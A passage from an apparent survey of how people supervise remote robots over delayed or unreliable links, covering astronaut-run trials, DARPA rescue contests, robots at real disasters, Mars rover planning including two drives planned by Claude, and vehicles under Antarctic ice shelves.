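Astronauts on the International Space Station have supervised robots on the ground under conditions closer to a real mission. The German Aerospace Center and the European Space Agency ran one series of these experiments, SUPVIS Justin, in 2017 and 2018. The space-station experiment in the survey by Wang and colleagues comes from this series. The robot, Rollin' Justin, has a humanoid upper body on wheels, and it worked among solar panels in a mock Martian landscape near Munich. Astronauts got it to inspect and service the panels without steering its arms, by choosing commands on a tablet, such as inspecting a panel or replacing a faulty part. The tablet offered only commands that made sense in the robot's current situation.

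A later series, Surface Avatar, began in 2022 and gave astronauts more than one robot and more than one level of command. They could assign a whole task or steer a robot directly with a joystick or a force-feedback hand controller. This is a sensible answer to the specification gap, since a person can step in when the robot has no suitable routine, but it depends on the link. The round trip between the station and the ground usually takes less than a second, which makes steering uncomfortable but possible. Between Earth and Mars, the delay would be too long for steering, and operators could only assign tasks.

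These demonstrations involved a handful of highly trained people. They are good evidence that astronauts can supervise a capable robot by assigning it tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much a given delay or outage reduces performance. Measuring that would require the same astronauts to repeat the same tasks over different links.

### Surprise, stakes and permission

Almost everyone in these experiments knew that a delay was coming. Black's students had practised for four and a half hours before the measurements began. A supervisor whose link fails twice a year gets no such practice, and studying such supervisors properly would take a long time. If an outage occurs once in a hundred hours of supervision, observing thirty outages takes 3,000 hours.

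Mistakes also had little consequence in these experiments. When a student made an error, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later, so the times cover only error-free attempts. McCandlish likewise averaged only the completed runs. While completing 30 runs, the three participants failed 4 times without a delay and 11 times with a 3.2-second delay. With a real robot, those 11 failures might matter far more than the extra 38 seconds.

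The largest omission is that operators had to work out how to do a task, such as putting a peg in a hole, but hardly ever whether they should do it. Southern's simulation comes closest, because its supervisor had to confirm each weapon launch. However, the model represented this confirmation with response times fitted to those of earlier participants, which help predict how long an approval takes but are of very little use in judging whether it is right. Researchers could test this with fairly ordinary equipment by showing people delayed pictures of ships that usually, but not always, match the description in their orders, and counting how many ships that don't match are approved as the delay increases.

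## Rescue robots in staged trials and real disasters

Rescuers have many tasks, little time and an intermittent link, whereas most of the laboratory operators had one small task and a nearly constant delay. The US agency DARPA imitated the rescuers' conditions in two contests, the Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, and the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. No survivor's life depended on either contest, so it helps to compare them with accounts of real disasters, although those accounts are far less tidy.

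### The Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was for robots that could do a first responder's work, such as opening a door or turning a valve. At the trials in December 2013, DARPA put a device between each team's control computers and its robot to deliberately degrade the link. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes how the device alternated between good and bad minutes. In a good minute, it passed 1 megabit per second in each direction, with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way. In a bad minute, it passed a tenth as much and the delay rose to half a second. At the bad rate, a one-megabyte picture takes 80 seconds to send, which is longer than the bad minute. A team that knew the schedule could save careful inspection for the good minutes, but the link to a robot in a collapsed building doesn't fail on a schedule.

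For the finals, DARPA split the link into two channels. According to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), one was two-way and always available but carried only 9,600 bits per second. The other was one-way and carried 300 megabits per second, but it kept cutting out. A picture that takes 14 minutes to send on the slow channel takes about 0.03 seconds on the fast one. Operators could therefore send short commands at any time, but had to wait for the fast channel to see anything in detail. Most teams sent high-level commands and did without force feedback.

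Teams could still do well by teleoperation. Team IHMC, from a research institute in Florida, came second with an operator closely directing its humanoid robot through eight tasks in an hour. But teleoperation was slow, partly because a person had to line up a computer model of the door or valve with the robot's sensor data to show the robot where to reach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that this meant waiting through several blackouts. A robot that can find the valve itself avoids those waits, even on a link of 9,600 bits per second. IHMC's current robot, Alex, gets through doors automatically in tens of seconds.

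The German team NimbRo got more out of its link to the robot Momaro by adding a computer to store and relay the robot's data. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how the team placed this computer between the robot's fast but unreliable wireless connection and the slow but reliable connection provided by DARPA's device. If the wireless connection loses a picture, the robot can send it again without using any of the slow connection's capacity. Rescuers could do much the same by leaving a computer at the entrance to a building.

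### One supervisor and four robots

The Subterranean Challenge was mainly a search task. In the final, each team had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and stand-ins for survivors, on an unfamiliar course of tunnels, caves and mock city spaces. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres of its true position. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, and teams had to bring their own radio network.

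Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes its run almost minute by minute. The team used two wheeled Husky robots, which carried radio relays to drop along the way, and two four-legged Spots, which could manage rougher ground. The software chose where to drop a relay based on the state of the link, the distance covered and whether the robot had turned a corner. The supervisor could also order a drop.

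The team expected its robots to lose contact, so it had them keep exploring when they did. A robot returned to radio range once it had three unreported finds, or once it had explored for five minutes with at least one. A find counted as unreported until its picture had arrived too. Every second, each robot broadcast its own list of finds and those of any robots it had heard from, without waiting for a reply, so one robot could carry another's list back into range.

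The link was better than the team had expected, so they used the spare bandwidth to send the supervisor one picture a second from each Spot. The supervisor took over a robot five times during the run.

| Start (min:s) | Robot | Time spent steering | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Spot D02 | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave corridor | Two objects found |
| 21:54 | Spot D01 | 10 min | Get through fog in a tunnel | Six objects found |
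| 35:04 | Husky H02 | 24 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Precaution only |
| 39:24 | Spot D02 | 3 min 20 s | Go down some stairs | Failed because the link kept dropping |
| 49:40 | Husky H01 | 21 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Precaution only |

Biggie and colleagues fairly describe the fleet as completely autonomous apart from these interventions, but the supervisor spent 18 of the 60 minutes steering, which earned eight of the team's 18 points.

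The robots' own reports accounted for 11 of the points. The supervisor added the rest by correcting the positions of two more finds and spotting five others in pictures from the Spots, after the robots' software had missed them. Those five included one of only two survivors the team found. Without the spare bandwidth, the robot would probably have walked past that survivor without anyone noticing.

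The team failed to score 22 objects. Its robots never reached 15 of them because of tight gaps, slippery ground and stairs leading down, and it reported one in the wrong place. The robots passed the other six, but their software didn't report them. Three of those were out of radio range. The supervisor had received data on the other three but was too busy to notice. In this run, supervisor overload therefore accounted for as many missed objects as the missing link did, and difficult terrain accounted for far more.

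One Husky also had a hardware failure after 37 minutes. Three minutes later, Spot D01 slipped on a rock and fell, 22 seconds after the supervisor had begun steering the other Spot towards the stairs. D01 had no software to detect a fall or get up again. The fall also threw off its position estimate, and it added a long, winding corridor that didn't exist to the team's map. In a real search, someone might have gone there to look for people.

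One run is too little evidence to tell good design from luck, but even the winning team scored only 23, finding little more than half of the objects. Another leading team, CSIRO Data61 from Australia, could run its robots at any level from teleoperation to full autonomy, and did best somewhere in between, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). The robots divided the work among themselves, and the supervisor could add tasks such as going to a particular place or dropping a relay.

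### World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue was at the World Trade Center in September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) is a first-hand account by the leader of one of the robot teams. Operators steered all the robots directly. They searched eight gaps in the rubble, for less than seven minutes each on average, and found remains but no survivors. In seven of the gaps they used shoebox-sized robots with a cable that carried power and signals.

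The exception was the Solem, a larger robot with a radio link. A crane operator had uncovered a network of tunnels, and the team had 20 minutes to search it before the cranes started work again. They chose the Solem because it was more than three times as fast as the cabled robots. Its link dropped out for a total of 1 minute and 40 seconds, then failed completely seven minutes into the run. By then the robot was on its way back and about 10 metres from the entrance. It had no software to find its way back into radio range, so it stayed where it was. The team tried to pull it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke, and nobody recovered the robot.

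Murphy attributes the loss to radio dropout in the rubble, but according to a report from AAAI, a society for artificial intelligence research, the antennas shorted. In either case, the robot might have been saved if it had been programmed to retrace its path when it lost contact, since it had little distance left to cover. But it would have had to do this almost blind, because the rough ground had made its own distance measurements useless.

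### Crandall Canyon, 2007

In August 2007, part of the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah collapsed on six miners, about 460 metres underground. After a second collapse killed three rescuers, the search relied mainly on boreholes. The manufacturer Inuktun built a tracked robot that was connected to more than a mile of cable and could just fit down a hole 22 centimetres wide.

Officials put the chance of losing the robot at 90%, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL, and the Los Angeles Times' *Camera fails to locate trapped miners* confirms that they decided to go ahead despite the high risk. The robot cost $35,000, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*, which is very little to pay for even a slim chance of finding someone alive.

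Cleaner's *Deep Reconnaissance* (2008) gives the robot engineer's account. On the first day, the winch failed and the robot fell until it jammed in the borehole. On the second, the ground shifted and deformed the hole when the robot was 3 metres from the bottom. On the third, the robot reached the mine floor through another hole, but its tracks were only 10 centimetres high and the loose coal was 60 centimetres deep. It travelled about two metres before mud covered its camera. The crew left it overnight, and by morning the hole had shifted again. They couldn't get the robot out, even after trying to break up the ground with a 180-kilogram chisel.

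The robot was too low to climb over the coal, and no amount of autonomy would have helped. The link doesn't seem to have been the problem, as the cable apparently carried its signals well enough. A radio signal couldn't have got through hundreds of metres of rock. The searchers did at least learn how bad conditions in the mine were.

### Fukushima, 2011 to 2024

After the tsunami of March 2011, radiation kept people out of much of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Two American PackBot robots began surveying the reactor buildings on 17 April (Asama, 2014, *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*). One of their operators kept an anonymous blog that soon disappeared from the internet, but IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* preserves parts of it.

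The operator found radio unreliable and practised with 300 metres of optical fibre on a reel. On some missions, one robot pulled a network cable into the building and served as a radio base station, while a second went further in without a cable. On 23 June, a man from the operator's head office moved the traffic cones that protected the cable and drove a truck over it two or three times. The link cut out each time but came back because the cable had sunk into soft mud and ash. A clean break would have stranded both robots, and no check of the robots or their orders would have covered that point of failure.

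The Japanese robot Quince arrived in June. Tests at a similar plant had shown that radio wouldn't work reliably inside the reactor buildings, so its developers gave it a cable. On 20 October, Quince climbed to the fifth floor of the unit 2 building and completed its survey, but got stuck on the third floor on the way back.

The accounts differ on what happened first. Asama says that communication problems left the robot unable to move, while Nuclear Engineering International says that its cable snagged. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* (2011) says that Quince became immobilised and only later lost contact. If the link failed first, a robot able to drive itself downstairs might have got out, provided the cable did not hold it back. If the cable snagged first, autonomy would have helped little without a way to cut the cable.

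According to the Asahi report, workers expected to fetch Quince by hand if experts couldn't restart it. Quince had measured 40 millisieverts an hour on the third floor, so half an hour there would have given a worker a dose of 20 millisieverts. The US$6 million robot was still in the building seventeen months later, according to The Star's *Japan's long war to shut down Fukushima* (2013). That price is 170 times that of the Crandall Canyon robot and presumably includes some development costs. Quince's successors had a device that wound in the cable automatically. A later robot also reached the fifth floor, according to Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot*.

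In September 2024, a robot called Telesco was about to collect the first sample of melted fuel from one of the plant's reactors when its video feeds failed. The plant's owner stopped the mission, for the second time in less than a month, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. This was decommissioning work, and the fuel had been there for 13 years, so a further delay mattered little. A rescue team with someone trapped inside might have carried on with a poorer view.

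Rescuers still use ground robots rather haphazardly. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy says that most are donated by the military. Disasters are rare, so a robot bought for the next one may sit unused for years, with nobody trained to operate it when it is needed. This also limits the evidence. Rescuers had used robots in only 28 disasters by 2012, and the fullest accounts come from the people who built or operated the robots.

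### Cable or radio

A cable avoids most of the problems of radio in steel and concrete. It provides high bandwidth, can carry power, and lets people pull on the robot. At the World Trade Center, the second operator pulled the cable about eight times per run to prevent tangles, and used it about nine times to help the robot climb or get deeper into the rubble. When the Solem turned over, its operators righted it by pulling on its safety rope.

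Cables also have considerable disadvantages. Every cabled robot needed a second person. At the World Trade Center, one cable caught on steel reinforcing bars as the robot climbed out of a boiler room. The robot had found a promising gap, so rescue workers propped the gap open, went in and retrieved the robot on the way. Quince, however, got stuck where workers couldn't easily reach it.

Better autonomy helps radio-linked robots much more than cabled ones. A robot that loses its radio link can still move, so a fallback such as returning to the last place with a signal can be very useful. A snagged cable stops the robot from moving even while the link still works, so a better winch or a way to release the cable may help more than better autonomy.

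According to the AAAI report, Murphy expected cables to largely fall out of use. In *Trial by Fire*, though, Murphy argues that rescue robots will always need at least a safety rope, and recommends adding a communication line to it. This works well for a short trip into a hole. For a search of several floors or a long tunnel, the Fukushima arrangement makes more sense, with a cable to the first robot and radio beyond it. MARBLE's relays also have no cable to snag, but several radio hops can replace a cable only if every hop works.

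### Waiting and making things worse

Losing robots is expensive, but people can die if a search takes too long. After the accident at the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, rescuers repeatedly stopped to set up communications as they advanced. They took more than a day to reach the trapped miners, and only one survived. The roboticist Red Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a robot might have driven to them "quickly and uneventfully". Robots can explore mines without a communication link. Another Carnegie Mellon project, *A Campaign in Autonomous Mine Mapping*, built one for abandoned mines, where there was no communication and little chance of recovering it. But an abandoned mine has no survivors for a robot to hurt, and a robot at Sago could have had many kinds of accident.

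Coal mines often contain methane, which a spark from a robot could ignite. In *China and West Virginia* (2010), a post on the website of CRASAR, the rescue robotics centre she directed, Murphy said she knew of only one robot designed to work in methane without causing an explosion. This protection is a good onboard constraint because it works without a communication link and doesn't require the robot to recognise anything. But it also made the robot much bigger and heavier, and so probably less able to get through the rubble.

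A robot can also knock loose rubble onto a survivor. It can measure its weight, speed and perhaps how hard it is pushing, but not whether the slab beneath it will hold. Climbing the wrong slab may kill the survivor, while following the wrong lifeboat only wastes some time. In the act-or-wait model, rescue can therefore raise both the harm from a wrong action and the loss from waiting.

Nobody has a map of a collapsed building, so rescuers can't check a robot's route before it goes in. They can only check general instructions, such as when to return and what to avoid, by testing them elsewhere. MARBLE's team did this in a gold mine, a university building and a parking garage. The appendix to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* lists two months of field tests before the final, compared with two or three weeks before each earlier round. That is probably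 why the robots handled so much of an unfamiliar course. One of them walked under a trap door, detected that it had closed, and marked the way as blocked.

General limits also have to be cautious, because they apply everywhere. The team set its planning software to assume that the robots needed plenty of room, which kept them from getting stuck but also kept them out of some of the narrower passages. At the World Trade Center, most gaps were less than a metre wide. Rescuers who use such a limit need to know which gaps the robot skipped, or they may mistake an unsearched space for an empty one.

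Testing the whole robot in advance is also better than improvising on the day. Murphy says in the 2025 interview that it is normally unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because "you must not make things worse". Crandall Canyon was an exception because the company had built the new robot entirely from existing technology, combined in a different way.

### Decisions about people

Even when a robot takes a perfect route, people can miss what it has found. At the World Trade Center, a camera recorded three sets of human remains in one gap. The rescuers at the site identified only one, although several watched the video repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy thinks that fatigue contributed. A better link wouldn't have helped, since the pictures had already arrived, but software that highlighted unusual shapes or colours might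 have.

Software also makes mistakes. MARBLE's supervisor went through 21 automatic reports to score six visible objects; ten of the reports were false alarms and five were repeats. The supervisor could dismiss those 15 quickly because they came with pictures. A robot out of contact would have to decide by itself, and its errors may lead rescuers to dig for hours where there is no survivor or to never recheck a room it wrongly judged empty.

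This is a good reason to let a robot report signs of life and bring back pictures during an outage, but not to let it decide that a room has no survivors. Rescue workers already check what their dogs and search cameras find, and Murphy says they don't trust fully autonomous robots. Their caution is reasonable, given that MARBLE's robots missed one of the two survivors for which the team scored points.

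Choosing whom to reach first is harder still. The choice depends on how badly each person is hurt, how long it would take to dig them out, and who else is waiting. Much of this is information a robot inside the rubble can't determine. The Subterranean Challenge didn't test such choices, because a survivor was worth one point, the same as a drill or a backpack.

MARBLE's return rule likewise treated all finds alike. In a real rescue, the team might want a robot to return as soon as it found a living person, without waiting for five minutes or two more finds, but it might then turn back just before reaching someone in a worse state. A robot carrying a relay could leave it beside the first person and keep searching, provided that the relay reached the network. Otherwise, the rescuers have to decide before the robot leaves whether an early report is worth more than a longer search.

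## Operating records from Mars and from under the ice

Rover teams also have to settle such questions before the robot sets off, but they have hours to do it and no one is waiting for help. They have planned drives in advance for 28 years, the longest record of using pre-validated instructions. Vehicles that explore the sea beneath Antarctic ice shelves carry similar instructions, but their record is much shorter and some of them never came back.

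### A planning day

The team starts with whatever data the rover sent after its last day's work. Scientists choose rocks, and the drivers study pictures from the ground and from orbit to find a way there. They mark the route with waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA. The drivers can also draw keepout zones around ground they consider risky.

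Next, they run the commands through a simulation of the rover and correct anything that looks wrong. According to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network then send the finished plan to an orbiter, which relays it to the rover. The rover then works alone. Its report arrives later and becomes the starting point for the next plan.

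Supervisors need fallbacks for when a robot's report is late, and a good one is an instruction that doesn't depend on the missing data. *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858* (Schwenzer, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, when data from the Curiosity rover didn't arrive in time for the planning meeting. The team had to write instructions for two Martian days without knowing exactly where the rover was. They couldn't aim its laser at a particular rock, so they twice told the rover to pick a target itself, using software called AEGIS. The team normally uses AEGIS after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new surroundings. They filled much of the remaining time with observations of the atmosphere, such as films of dust devils.

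Careful planning can also help a robot that steers itself travel farther. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, then a record for one day on Mars, and steered itself for 403 of them. The team had worked out beforehand how early the motors would be warm enough to start, how late the rover could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras, and when the Sun would be low enough for the rover to take a bearing from it.

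### Steering moves to the rover

*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, breaks down Perseverance's driving up to 11 December 2025 by how much autonomy the rover was given.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground ahead and steers around obstacles and keepout zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground ahead and stops if an obstacle is in the way | 257 m | 0.6% |
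| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its cameras show | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

(The shares leave 0.7% unaccounted for.)

In the first mode, software called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav) chooses the path. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, picks a path without obstacles and sends steering commands to the wheels, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. Perseverance once used its self-driving system, AutoNav, to cross a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, with people choosing only the general route. The crossing took about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed, JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports.

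The usual figure for Perseverance's autonomous driving is higher than the 75% in the table. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts it at about 90% by October 2024, against 6.2% for Curiosity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, also give about 90%, for the first 32.1 kilometres, and Maimone and colleagues themselves write that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. The higher figures probably include drives on which the rover mapped the ground but didn't use the map, following the path from Earth instead. These drives made up about 15% of the distance in an earlier tally. Since the rover wasn't using its map to avoid rocks on them, 75% is the better measure of how much of the steering has moved on board.

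The rover averaged 93 metres an hour when it steered around obstacles itself and 82 when it followed a path from Earth, which shows that onboard checking no longer has to slow a rover down. Maimone and colleagues credit a second processor, with a chip that speeds up image processing. The comparison doesn't prove that the rover drives better alone, because drivers on Earth may keep the hardest ground for themselves.

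Keepout zones are of little use if the rover doesn't know where it is. Perseverance tracks its movement by comparing successive pictures, a method called visual odometry, but small errors add up over a long drive. In February 2026, after driving 159 metres, the rover corrected its position on its own by matching its pictures to an orbital map that the team had uploaded two months earlier.

The processor for this job is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but it has no protection against radiation, and tests found at least 46 memory cells that couldn't reliably hold a value. The software therefore avoids those cells, repeats the calculation, and accepts an answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. As in runtime assurance, a simple check makes it safe to use a component that isn't fully trusted. On the February drive, the first attempt failed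 a memory check and the next two matched.

### The On Board Planner

For more than two years after Perseverance landed, its plans also fixed each activity's start time. Those times are hard to predict from Earth because a drive may take longer than expected, and motors need more heating on a cold morning than at noon. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that planners therefore overestimated how long activities would take and added a margin. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next one was due.

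Perseverance's idle time has fallen significantly since the mission switched to software called the On Board Planner on 5 October 2023, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The software makes a new schedule whenever a plan starts, the rover wakes up, an activity fails or ends early or late, or a timer runs out. It places activities one at a time, without going back to move earlier ones. This may miss a better schedule, but it saves computing time and allowed the team to prove that the calculation always ends.

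People still choose the rover's activities, and the software schedules them along with motor heating and sleep. The rover has to sleep because it uses more power awake than it generates. People can also mark some activities as optional, and the rover does these only if it has energy and time to spare.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days and had run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. The naval researchers read all 19 routes through their plan, but nobody could read every route through one of these. Even if each of the 16 scheduler runs had only two possible results, a single day could unfold in 65,536 ways.

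The team had to validate the planner differently, by testing its functions one by one and turning plans that the rover had already carried out into test scenarios. They then tried it on Mars three times between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed training before regular use began. People therefore validate the scheduler and the limits on each activity rather than the exact schedule. They still have to foresee how one delay causes another. For example, if taking pictures runs long, it can push a drive past its latest start time, so the plan should include a cutoff for the pictures.

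Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the team to return to fixed schedules. The team did return to them for the weeks when Mars was behind the Sun, the longest routine outage of the mission. Chien doesn't give a reason, but a fixed timetable is easier to predict, which may matter more when nobody can correct a mistake for three weeks. This is a counterexample to the idea that a worse link always calls for more decisions on board.

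The benefit seems real but moderate. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. An earlier, informal analysis by Chien covered over 300 Martian days and found that the rover had completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its other work. That count leaves out the effect Chien considers more valuable. A rover that ends the day with more energy needs fewer days just to recharge, so it finishes its main work sooner. This makes a total above 10% plausible, but scientists had marked the optional activities as ones they could do without, so those activities may have added less than 7.7% to the science.

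*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had controlled the rover for over 700 days by December 2025. This is much better evidence than any of the laboratory studies, although it comes from the people who built the software. It covers only scheduling, where a mistake by the planner would usually waste time or energy and separate fault protection would still guard the hardware.

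### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL let an AI model choose a Mars rover's waypoints, a job human drivers had always done. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* is an account by Anthropic, the company that makes the model, Claude. JPL's engineers gave Claude information from years of driving the rover as a guide to what a good route looked like. Claude also had high-resolution orbital pictures and measurements of the ground's slope.

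From these, the model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had developed for earlier rovers. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of Perseverance and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected position along the route. They made minor changes and sent the plan to Mars.

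Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's average when it steers around obstacles. Mars was about 362 million kilometres away, so a signal took about 20 minutes each way.

The plan passed through four layers of checking, and the published accounts credit only one of them with a specific catch. The human drivers had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The ripples were clearer in the ground pictures, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. (JPL's release describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners" and from the same images that they use. Anthropic's account is more modest and probably more exact.)

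The other layers are harder to judge. Claude's review led to revisions, but neither account describes them. The simulation can reveal a command that the flight software wouldn't accept or a path that passes too close to a known hazard, but not a hazard that nobody has entered. AutoNav deals with obstacles between waypoints. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes for the second drive, but not a list of the obstacles the rover avoided.

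If the drivers had missed the ripples, AutoNav might have missed them too, because it looks for obstacles by their shape, and soft sand can be almost flat. It would have detected a boulder much more easily. The rover also measures wheel slip and would probably have stopped if it had begun to dig in, but by then it would have been in the sand. The human check was therefore most useful for a hazard that the onboard check handles badly. It might have been unnecessary if Claude had also received the ground pictures.

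The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time it takes to plan a route. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team in just over a year, reducing its size by 53%, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40% of them. A smaller team has more reason to let a model draft the route, but it also has fewer people to notice problems like the ripples.

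Perseverance broke the off-world distance record on 11 October 2026, having driven more than 45 kilometres since landing, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The two drives Claude planned account for about 1% of that distance. They show that the procedure works, but it would take many more drives on varied ground to tell whether a model plans safer routes than people do.

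### What the planners missed

Most of the serious surprises on Mars have come from the ground. In 2005, the rover Opportunity drove into a ripple of loose sand. The commands were valid and the rover carried them out, but its wheels turned much further than it moved, and it dug itself in. The team needed 39 Martian days to get it out, using a test rover in a sandbox on Earth to work out how. After that, the team had rovers check more often for slipping.

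In 2009 the Spirit rover broke through a crust into soft sand. The team tried for months to free it, but it eventually lost power, according to Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*. Experts on Earth had plenty of time to think about each move, but none of the moves they could send was enough to free the rover.

Perseverance had a milder version of the same problem in the autumn of 2024, when it began to climb out of Jezero Crater. A slope called Summerland Trail was so loose that the rover repeatedly stopped with faults, even after the team raised the limit on wheel slip. The planners had expected an easy climb because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. They noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, where the grip might be better. The rover reached the rocks and then the top by driving sideways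 across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both.

Here the onboard limit caught what the planning had missed. It couldn't solve the problem, but it stopped the rover before it got badly stuck, giving people as much time as they wanted to find another route. This division of work suits Mars very well, but it depends on the rover being safe when it stops, as it was on that hillside and usually is elsewhere on the planet.

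Visual odometry worked 99.83% of the time, but it failed 34 times over 75 metres of featureless ground, where the rover's cameras had too little to track. Those failures were 42% of the mission's total, and they stopped two drives. Because the failures were clustered, like lost messages on a radio link, the overall success rate was a poor guide to the risk on that stretch.

For the third drive, the planners relaxed the limit by switching off the usual response to failed tracking and requiring only one success every 20 metres. According to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground there had been firm. Tracking failed for another 26 metres and then recovered. This is a good example of how to override an onboard limit over a bad link, because the engineers had time to consider the limit's purpose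 and loosened it instead of removing it.

A limit can also be too strict from the start. When Perseverance landed, ENav was limited to slopes of at most 16 degrees, based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. The limit did little harm on the crater floor. But from March to May 2024 the rover met steeper, rockier ground and couldn't use AutoNav at all for two months. Engineers revised the limits and parts of the software, but the full update didn't go into use until August 2025. Even then they kept some changes switched off, because they had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment and hadn't finished the driving tests.

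The robot arm shows how disruptive false stops can be. In December 2021 it halted while leaving its storage position because a sideways force exceeded the limit by one newton, about the weight of a small apple on Earth. The team raised the limit, but similar faults occurred in August and October 2024, probably because the rover was tilted and cold. The team then designed limits specifically for that position, which still kept the arm within its structural strength. Limits designed for a specific situation take more work but can be less strict.

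Good limits also let supervisors take risks. In 2025 scientists wanted to grind the surface of a small rock that seemed likely to turn under the drill. The engineers decided that a turning rock might stop the operation but wouldn't damage the rover, so they went ahead. The rock moved across the ground until the arm detected a loss of force and stopped. By then the drill had gone deep enough for the scientists to study the rock. The engineers had taken a similar risk on an earlier target, but the drill slipped before it had ground a usable patch. Recovering from such a stop often takes one or more days, a delay worth risking for a chance to study a valuable rock.

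Sometimes neither the plan nor a limit prevents a failure. Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock core failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, *Planetary Exploration 3.0*). The drill worked as commanded, but the sample tube was empty.

Ono and colleagues argue that the Mars approach won't work in the outer Solar System. NASA could correct its assumptions about Mars over 22 missions, each more ambitious than the last. A journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so a similar series would take centuries. Engineers would have to send a complicated robot to a place they knew very little about, without being able to specify all its behaviour beforehand. Ono and colleagues therefore want spacecraft that can change their functions through software after they arrive. Such spacecraft are clearly needed, but they are difficult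 to check because a robot with more possible behaviours can go wrong in more ways.

JPL's CADRE demonstration is a smaller step, in which a few small rovers would explore part of the Moon together and divide the work among themselves. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) presents CADRE's planning software. The Moon is a sensible place for this test because people can still intervene within seconds while the rovers operate on their own.

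### Under an ice shelf

An ice shelf is a floating sheet of ice, often hundreds of metres thick, that extends from the land over the sea. A vehicle beneath it has no satellite navigation or radio, and usually no contact with its ship once it is out of acoustic range. Its operators write a mission script with depths, headings, turning points and a place to meet the ship. They can check the script for mistakes, but they often have no map to check it against, because the purpose of the mission is to make one.

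In open water, an underwater vehicle has a simple and reliable response to a fault. It drops a weight, floats to the surface and calls for help by radio. Under an ice shelf, the same action pins it against the ice, where nobody can reach it. The safest fallback there is to return the way it came, but this requires power, propulsion and navigation, any of which the fault may have affected.

Britain's Autosub2 was lost beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005, after an earlier mission there had succeeded. The inquiry, which Strutt (2006) wrote up, couldn't establish the cause but considered a loss of power or an abort command most likely. If an abort command was the cause, the vehicle may have been lost because of a fallback that would have saved it in open water.

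Ran, an underwater vehicle owned by the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, spent 27 days in 2022 surveying beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf. It travelled more than 1,000 kilometres and went as far as 17 kilometres under the ice. Its operators brought it back in January 2024 to see what had changed. It completed one dive under the ice and disappeared on a later one, a loss they could not have predicted from its successful 2022 survey.

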